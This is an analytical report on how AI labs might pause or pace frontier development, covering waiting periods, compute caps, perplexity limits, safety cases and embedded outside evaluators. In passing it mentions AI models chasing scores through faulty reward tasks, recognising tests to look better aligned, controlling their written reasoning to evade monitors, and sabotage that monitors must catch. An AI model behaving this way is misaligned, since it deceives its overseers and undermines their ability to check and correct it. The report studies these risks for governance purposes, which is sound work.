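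A 14-day wait could cause a four-week delay because the lab waits again with each new model. Suppose each model lets the lab do research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the lab works at half the speed it could, so it loses seven days. The next model arrives seven days late, and the lab loses another seven days by waiting again. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then delay the lab by 42 days in this example, or by 84 if research stopped completely during each one.

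More generally, if a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days costs

*W* × (1 − 1/*g*)

days per generation. With *g* = 1.1, a 14-day wait costs little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore do very little while models are only a modest help to researchers, and more as each new model speeds up the work by a larger factor.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest takeoff model for superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are a little longer than Lifland's for TED-AI, as expected for a later milestone, but they don't independently confirm Lifland's figures, because they come from the same model. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock reply that research would continue with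 the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example of a lab today spends 64% of its compute on such research and 19% on serving customers. Tadepalli's formula can check whether a year is plausible. (15/64)^0.45 is about 0.52, so the lab's software progress would run at roughly half speed, and it would fall a year behind in a little over two years. The real loss would probably be greater, because the lab's AI workers also run on research compute, so the cap would reduce their number. Larsen and Dean still think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want to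 use it to set up something more durable.

| Measure | Estimate by | What arrives later | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Lifland | SAR / TED-AI | About 2 weeks / 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
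| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | SAR / TED-AI | About 2 months / 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the AI Futures Project posting as elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps to waits. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a wait has most of its effect later, so they would ideally combine the two. They also consider a "freeze", under which a lab picks a level of capability and never uses models above it for AI research. A freeze would eventually slow research more than a wait, because under a wait the permitted model keeps improving.

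The importance of restricting compute, relative to restricting which models researchers may use, depends partly on what has sped up research so far. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, reasoning that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, restricting compute is relatively more important than METR's estimate implies.

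All of these numbers are uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much one assumption can change the result. It uses a variant of the project's model in which AI improves slowly at judging whether a good experimental result will be useful in practice, because such judgments are hard to check. In that variant, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If the skill improves six times as fast, in line with the original model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. This 20-month difference is larger than any delay in the table.

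The modeled delays are probably somewhat more reliable than the dates, since an error in the model affects the forecasts both with and without a pause. But an error can still change the delays. If AI speeds up research less than the project expects, waiting periods will delay labs less, though everyone will also have more time before the dangerous systems arrive.

### Does progress catch up afterwards?

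Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang, a stock of unused hardware and ideas that builds up during a pause because chip makers keep delivering and researchers keep working. When the pause ends, they expect the lab to put everything into its next training run, causing a jump in capability. If so, the pause has gained little time and has replaced several small steps with one large one, leaving people less opportunity to study the models in between.

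The objection has influenced the design of waiting periods. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a lab may use a model internally, but would let the lab continue training during that period. annawang argues that delaying training "results in an algorithmic overhang" and that labs would submit fewer versions of a model for testing if each submission stopped training.

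Compute growth gives a rough estimate of how big an overhang would be. In Ronbodkin's model, as in the AI Futures Project's, compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. At that rate, a lab has about 13% more compute after six weeks and 2.8 times as much after a year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures how much new ideas have improved training efficiency. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is 7% to 8% in six weeks.

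Together, the extra hardware and ideas are equivalent to about 20% more compute after a six-week pause, and a little over five times the compute after a one-year pause. Under the scaling law for pretraining loss described earlier, the six-week overhang would lower the loss by about 1% and the one-year overhang by about 8%. A 1% drop is hardly a jump, but an 8% drop could well be one, since small changes in average loss can accompany large changes in skill.

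These figures may be too low for a leading lab. Patel and Han used public methods and training runs of at most 10^19 operations, millions of times smaller than those at the frontier. OpenAI's recent results suggest much faster progress, and Lorica reports that the company's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing. Most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiment came from data rather than models, and staff could keep collecting and filtering data during a pretraining delay because that work doesn't require a large run.

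Ideas that researchers collect during a pause may be more or less useful than they look. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small experiments might drop such a method because its benefit looked too small. If they kept it, the first large run after the pause could turn out better than anyone predicted. Davidson thinks the effect on the overall pace of progress is probably small, because labs seem to measure their progress every few months. A pause that stopped all large runs for a year would prevent those measurements and make the size of the following jump harder to forecast.

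Supporters of pauses can answer that even a lab that recovers all the lost ground only reaches the level it would have reached without the pause. It usually recovers less, because its researchers have spent the pause without the help of the model they didn't train. The lab also keeps the benefit of any time it spent studying and securing its existing models. This answers the charge that a pause is useless, but not the worry about a sudden jump in capabilities.

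The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. If a lab delays only pretraining, research ideas keep accumulating, whereas a cap on research compute also slows the search for ideas. Under a cap, however, the lab still has its chips, which serve customers and could return to research the day the cap ends. Labs could reduce the jump in capability after a pause by agreeing in advance how much more capable the next model may be. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed something similar, with common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes a model capable.

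Another critic expects the opposite of an overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment and investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". Once investors lost confidence, the chips wouldn't get built, and progress would depend only on the slow improvement of hardware. A short pause could then delay progress by many years. This objection and the overhang objection can't both be true of the same pause, because hardware doesn't pile up if nobody is paying for it.

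The evidence so far counts against fears that pauses of a few weeks will cause a large overhang or an AI winter. The calculated overhang is small, and the pauses in the summer of 2026 didn't cause an AI winter. Either could matter in a year-long pause across the industry, which nobody has tried. Some loss of investment would make an overhang smaller, so the two effects might partly cancel, but there is no good reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

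### How much delay forecasters expect

The estimates above give the effect of a measure if labs adopt it. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, asked a panel how much delay is likely in practice. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind, voluntary or compulsory, delays TED-AI by at least a year. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned the forecasts, and Oscar published them on its behalf in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

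Oscar calculated a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight from the panel's answers. The mean is higher because a few of the delays are very long. Adding the whole range of possible delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. Four months is far more than any single voluntary measure has achieved, so the panel must expect either many more voluntary measures or help from governments.

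Some forecasters thought that existing safety measures might already have guaranteed a month of delay. For longer delays, one or two companies can slow down by themselves, but getting everyone near the frontier to do so is harder and may require government action, which the forecasters considered more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down too.

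They were also split on whether government action would cause even a month's delay. Four put the chance at 25% to 30% and four at 55% to 70%, and the lower group tended to expect advanced AI soonest. Oscar's calculation doesn't account for this pattern, because it treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten. Oscar acknowledges this weakness and expects that governments would do more if they had longer to react, which would make delay least likely when people have the least time to prepare.

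### What a delay costs

The most obvious drawback of a pause is that the benefits of AI arrive later. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a pause delays such cures by a year, people who would have lived will die. The capability delay is the better guide to this harm, as it is to the time gained. A pause that holds AI back by three days postpones most of the benefits by about three days.

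A toy calculation shows how disagreement about longer delays depends on how much they would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, but there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe at the start wipes out all of it. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 50, or 40 years' worth. A year's delay leaves 49 years, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe below about 18.4%, a reduction of about 1.6 percentage points. Amodei expects a year of safety work to reduce the risk by much more than that.

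The result changes if a pause might never end. If there is a 5% chance that it permanently prevents advanced AI, the risk of catastrophe would have to fall below about 14% for the pause to be worthwhile. Wolajacy fears this outcome, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence. How much a one-year pause seems to sacrifice therefore depends on whether someone expects work to resume easily or expects a lasting ban or a collapse in investment. The calculation also leaves out everything a catastrophe would destroy besides the benefits of AI, and including those losses would strengthen the case for delay.

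Labs may be able to reduce risk without delaying more capable AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources of extra compute for safety research. Taking it from capabilities research delays milestones, while taking it from customers reduces their service for a while but keeps the milestones on schedule. In Gan's economic model, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

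That would make delay seem almost unnecessary, but the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody knows. If safety research needs calendar time for people to think or check results, as interpretability seems to, extra chips can't fully replace that time. There may also be little compute to divert from customers. Larsen and Dean's example lab spends only 19% of its compute on them, and their payments help fund the rest.

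The other main drawback of a pause is a shorter lead. A lead in capability shrinks only by the capability delay, which Lifland puts at two or three days for this pause. Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" may still be right for sales, since a rival could have the better product for that long. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can accept a slowdown because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, which matters more than a few months of research.

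A stricter pause would use up much more of a lab's lead. A lab that is three months ahead and stops everything for six weeks has only about half its lead left. If it then finds something alarming in testing, it will have less time to deal with the problem before a rival reaches the same point.

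## What should start a pause, and what should end it?

A lab that pauses too early uses up its lead before there is much to find, but if it waits too long, it may already be running a dangerous model. Labs can try to avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance what will make them stop and what will let them continue. The main proposals use five kinds of rule.

| Rule | What someone must measure | Who judges | How it could fail |
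|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do a stated dangerous task | Usually the lab | The tests miss the ability |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence shows that the next step is safe enough | The lab or outside assessors | Nobody can estimate the risk well |
| Fixed waiting period | When training ended, and whether the model is new enough to count | The lab, or a government agency if a law requires the wait | Time runs out before testers have learned much |
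| Cap on capabilities compute | How much computing each job used, and for what | The lab, with auditors checking | The lab mislabels research, or better algorithms make up for the lost compute |
| Limit on pretraining loss | How well a pretrained model predicts a fixed text | Not yet settled | Reinforcement learning adds the missing ability, or the lab makes its loss look worse |

### Stopping at a capability threshold

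According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's original version set out levels of capability and the protections each would require.

Anthropic also promised at first to test a model again each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so using the same chips twice as efficiently doubles it. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would start at 100. A test at 99 units would find nothing, but the next one, at 396, would give the warning in time.

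This worked only as long as effective compute was a good guide to ability. Kaplan now considers total training compute a much worse guide than pretraining loss, according to a detailed account by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York still use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, and most of this year's Claude models fall below it. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as labs turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer.

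OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a current example of a threshold policy. The company starts with automated tests, which it can run on many versions of a model, and then has experts study the model more closely. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in cybersecurity by attacks on real systems. It can't try out these attacks, so its staff have to infer what a model could do from the model's results on a few systems they control.

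The margin for error depends on how OpenAI treats doubt. The company slowed its work on Astra once it could not rule out Critical abilities, more than three weeks before it had good evidence of them. This is safer than waiting for proof, but the margin has no fixed size, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same results rule out Critical abilities.

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release, because a model that capable could do damage from inside the lab. A group of OpenAI's own staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

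OpenAI can resume development once it has specified adequate safeguards, and it decides what is adequate. It began selling Astra two days after rating it Critical. The timing may have been right, but outsiders had little to compare the decision with.

Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July instead combines a roadmap of safety work with regular risk reports and external review. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Anthropic has improved the checking of its judgments but made it harder to say which test result would oblige it to stop. GovAI thinks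 this is better, on balance, than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow.

### Continuing only with a safety case

Under a threshold policy, a lab may continue until a test gives it a reason to stop. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the lab to show that the next step is safe enough before taking it.

Suppose a lab wants to begin reinforcement learning on a new model. It might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect any attempt, and that staff can stop the run before the model does any harm. Assessors can check each claim separately by searching the network for a way out, planting bad behavior to see if the monitor catches it, and timing the shutdown. A claim that the model wouldn't try to escape would be much harder to assess, because good behavior in tests is weak evidence when a model can recognize a test.

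In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project described a way to use safety cases to set the pace of the whole industry. Independent assessors would estimate the risk at each company, and the government would enforce a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The group called this its best guess at the ideal system. Companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

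Such a rule would also be hard for assessors to apply. In the example, they would have to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% monthly risk for a kind of event that has never happened. Over a year, those risks add up to about 11% and 31%. Lifland and colleagues worried that, because the estimates are so subjective, the system would cope badly with an incompetent or malicious government.

By December the group was openly arguing against the approach in a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland cites it as the group's answer to Amodei and writes that disputed judgment calls about blocking models seem impossible to avoid given the current state of the science. The group would instead cap research compute, because an auditor can count chips and hours without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

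Amodei would rather block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities than cap compute, because he thinks a model's risk depends heavily on how a lab builds it. If he is right, two labs with the same compute can pose very different risks, but a cap would hold both back equally. Under his rule, the more careful lab could move ahead sooner. He recognizes that officials could abuse the power to block models, so he wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

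Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. The two sides disagree mainly about which rule to rely on most to slow development while risk assessment is still so crude.

For now, the AI Futures Project has the better argument when a safety case would depend on a model's intentions. Amodei's approach looks much more practical when the safety case depends on containment, which assessors can test. A lab could reasonably require a safety case for containment before each training run and also cap its research compute.

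### Rules that don't require a verdict on danger

Enforcing a compute cap requires knowing what every chip was doing. Larsen and Dean propose that a lab log every job with its user, purpose and computing time. The lab would convert time on different chips to a common unit, use AI to help sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. It would also have to report what share of its customer conversations it later used for training, since serving customers can also be a way to collect training data.

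The weak point is separating capabilities research from safety research. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that there are many edge cases. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A strict definition would subject much of this work to the cap, while a loose one would let a lab relabel its capabilities research as safety research.

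Gan found in an economic model that a lab loses little by fixing how it divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. Research that does both is hard to classify.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also loosens as the lab grows. Suppose a lab cuts that share from 64% to 15%, while its total compute grows by 180% a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's model. After about 17 months, the lab would be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cut. A cap meant to last longer would have to tighten over time or limit the amount of compute instead of the share.

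The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a lab approaches the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run. The training-run limit is a backstop in case a lab hides some of its research. A government would have to collect the tax, but a lab could adopt the cap and the training-run limit by itself.

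A waiting period needs much less bookkeeping, because anyone with access to the lab's records can see when training ended. Deciding which models have to wait is harder. Amodei would apply the rule to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase that someone would have to define.

A waiting period ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything. Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this by letting a qualified agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially. No such agency can extend Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, but the company could get a similar effect by promising to wait until it has finished a published list of tests.

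### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In early September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared standards.

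For a text of *N* pieces, to which a model gave probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the two measures are:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the four pieces of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A better model might give them 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a loss of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.8. If labs had agreed on a minimum perplexity of 3, they could train the first model but not yet the second.

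Under the proposal, labs would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Labs would then work toward the next milestone before crossing the next limit.

Perplexity has several advantages as a trigger for a pause. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike most tests, has no maximum score. It can also give a warning before anyone has thought to test for a new ability. A lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so could pause before the stage in which models have been causing trouble.

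*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Scores are hard to compare between labs, they don't correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues think the first is fairly easy to solve, because a third party could test every lab's models on the same text. The second and fourth make it hard to choose the right moment for a limit, but this doesn't worry them much because they want AI to slow down immediately.

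### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on Anthropic's behalf on December 4. He published the company's loss figures, called Pachocki's article valuable, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But he thinks loss would make a poor limit on its own.

The main reason is that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

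| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company uses its own text and units. Within each company, though, capability rose a good deal while the loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

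OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, even though GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to train a model with a loss much below GPT-4's, it might have kept the promise until the end of 2025 without slowing down noticeably.

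However, Kaplan's examples come from a period when pretraining was barely improving. In 2026 it has been improving quickly at both companies. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. That model scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A limit adopted now would therefore hold labs back more than one adopted in 2024 would have.

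How much more is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its perplexity before reinforcement learning. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

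If the same holds for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Labs that could no longer improve their pretraining would probably also put more effort into everything else, which would make the slowdown smaller. Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a lab to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

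### Gaming the limit

Kaplan also objects that a lab could easily raise its measured loss. It could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or let its data drift away from the text used for the measurement, all without necessarily harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a lab gives up almost nothing by having a high one. But to get a low score on a broad test of finished models, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

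Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. In a less obvious version, one piece of text in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a trillion. That alone would raise its average loss by about 0.027, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 in the table, if OpenAI's units are the same.

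Auditors would notice a missing letter, but they might find it harder to decide whether an unusual training goal is a trick or a real improvement. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model a little further to bring out anything the lab has hidden. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number.

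### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan's last objection is that labs would respond by training smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks in this stage, and a mistake in one task's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports that such faulty tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Kaplan supports the objection with misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. So the models with stronger pretraining behaved better in the tests. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could explain part of its good score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't directly address the main worry. A direct test would give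 the same small model different amounts of reinforcement learning and compare the results.

Kaplan accepts that better pretraining has its own danger, because people can read less of a model's reasoning. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models. But he expects the models that monitor other models to improve too, and thinks limiting only pretraining is the greater risk. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster, and that may depend on how carefully a lab designs its rewards.

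Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic criticized other measures without naming one of its own, and a few days later Kaplan proposed several. Labs would keep using loss as an early warning and also track a broad capability score for finished models, how well models can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Lorica similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

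These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are less precise or available only later. METR's estimate of how much faster capabilities were advancing at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could have been certain whether the company had exceeded a limit of two. A score for a finished model comes only after reinforcement learning, when the model may already have caused an incident. Labs could use loss to decide whether to begin reinforcement learning and Kaplan's measures to decide whether to use the resulting model. Larsen and colleagues would support Pachocki's limits even without these additions, provided a reasonable third party judged whether labs had crossed them.

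### Ending a pause

Most of these proposals are more precise about when to pause than about when to resume. This matters because the costs of a pause, such as idle chips and lost sales, are visible every day, while its benefits are hard to see. If a lab hasn't said what it is waiting for, nobody inside can show that the work is unfinished when colleagues who want to resume point to those costs. The pause then usually lasts until a date someone chose in advance, or until a competitor releases something better.

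Anthropic's first hold on Claude ended that way, once rivals had narrowed the gap. Its current training delay lasts until January, or longer if safety work lags. Without a published standard for that work, outsiders won't be able to tell whether training that starts in January did so because the work succeeded or only because the planned delay was over.

A usable condition for ending a pause would name the test, the passing score and the person who decides. For example, a lab might resume training when its monitors catch every one of 299 hidden sabotage attempts devised by an outside team. That would show with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of such attempts. Anyone could see whether the lab had met this condition, but it would be a minimum, since a model's own attempts may be subtler than the ones people plant.

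A lab may also want a way to end a pause that achieves nothing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends pauses in which a lab stops training, moves its researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. He warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. Evidence of a rival's intentions is highly ambiguous, so a lab could make the condition for resuming clearer by setting a date by which specific rivals must have announced specific measures.

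How a lab resumes also matters. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and the lab can catch up with where it would have been. The essay on slowing AI progress recommends caps that rise over time, partly because nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable. Limits on loss could work the same way. In November, Anthropic's best internal model had a loss 0.012 lower than its best public model. If labs had agreed to lower loss in steps of 0.004 and to reach a milestone before each step, Anthropic would have had to reach three milestones to make that improvement.

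## How can outsiders check that a lab has slowed down?

Any limit that labs agree on, whether on loss or something else, depends on someone outside each lab knowing what it has trained. Outsiders mostly know what the labs choose to tell them. OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before the public learned that its September halt was over, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only once most of the training had resumed.

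### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can test the models a lab has released, but not the stronger ones it keeps to itself. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. This lack of access also makes pauses hard to confirm, because a lab that has stopped releasing models looks much the same from outside as one that has stopped training them.

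Outsiders also can't see when a lab's staff start using a new model. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a lab kept to a waiting period, because a waiting period restricts how staff use a model before outsiders get it.

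How a lab divides its compute is just as hidden. Data centers are difficult to conceal, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much compute a lab has. But a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are running models for customers or training the next model.

### What would count as proof

To check a training delay, an assessor would need the job records for all of the lab's computers, including rented ones, to look for any run above an agreed size. A lab could still keep the promise in name only by training its current model further on the data meant for the new one and calling the result an update, or by running the early part of the new training as a series of "experiments". It could also announce a delay to a run that wouldn't have been ready anyway. To rule that out, the assessor would need a schedule written before the lab decided on the delay. Such a schedule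 would show whether a LessWrong commenter was right to suspect that Anthropic would have spent these six weeks on later training regardless.

To verify a waiting period, an assessor has to know when training ended, who has used the new model, what they used it for, and whether any of its output went into training another model. A lab could also easily get around the rule by using checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved throughout training. A checkpoint from a few days before the end may be nearly as good as the final version, so the waiting period would barely slow the lab if researchers can use that checkpoint while the finished model is held back.

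To check a cap on capabilities research, the assessor needs to know what nearly every chip was doing. A lab could cheat by leaving some chips out of its accounts of compute use or by describing capabilities research as something else. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every kind of slowdown needs these accounts, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a lab that has promised not to use its new model for research could break the promise on computers that nobody is monitoring.

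### Evaluators inside the lab

Most of these records are confidential, so outsiders can check them only if the lab gives them access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, which he called the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. The evaluators are to check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes.

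Anthropic announced in October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under the update, evaluators must be experts in testing frontier models and independent of the lab, meaning they hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

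Outside evaluators struggle to be fully independent of labs because their work is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. An evaluator who can't work without such credits depends on the lab's goodwill, even though the credits aren't income. California's legislature has passed a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

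Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. Both work alongside employees and see what the public can't. But a bank supervisor works for the government, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can order changes, while evaluators are at Anthropic by invitation. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, which matters less because their agency can act on them. METR can only advise and publish, so it loses much of its influence if it can't publish its evidence. Even legal powers don't guarantee results. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

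Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 the company signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but thinks the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised, because each assessor gets only what its project needs. METR, for example, can examine checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and decide for itself what to look for.

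Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules are sensible for a study of alignment, the focus of OpenAI's first assessments, but the resulting reports may reveal little about whether the company is keeping to a pause.

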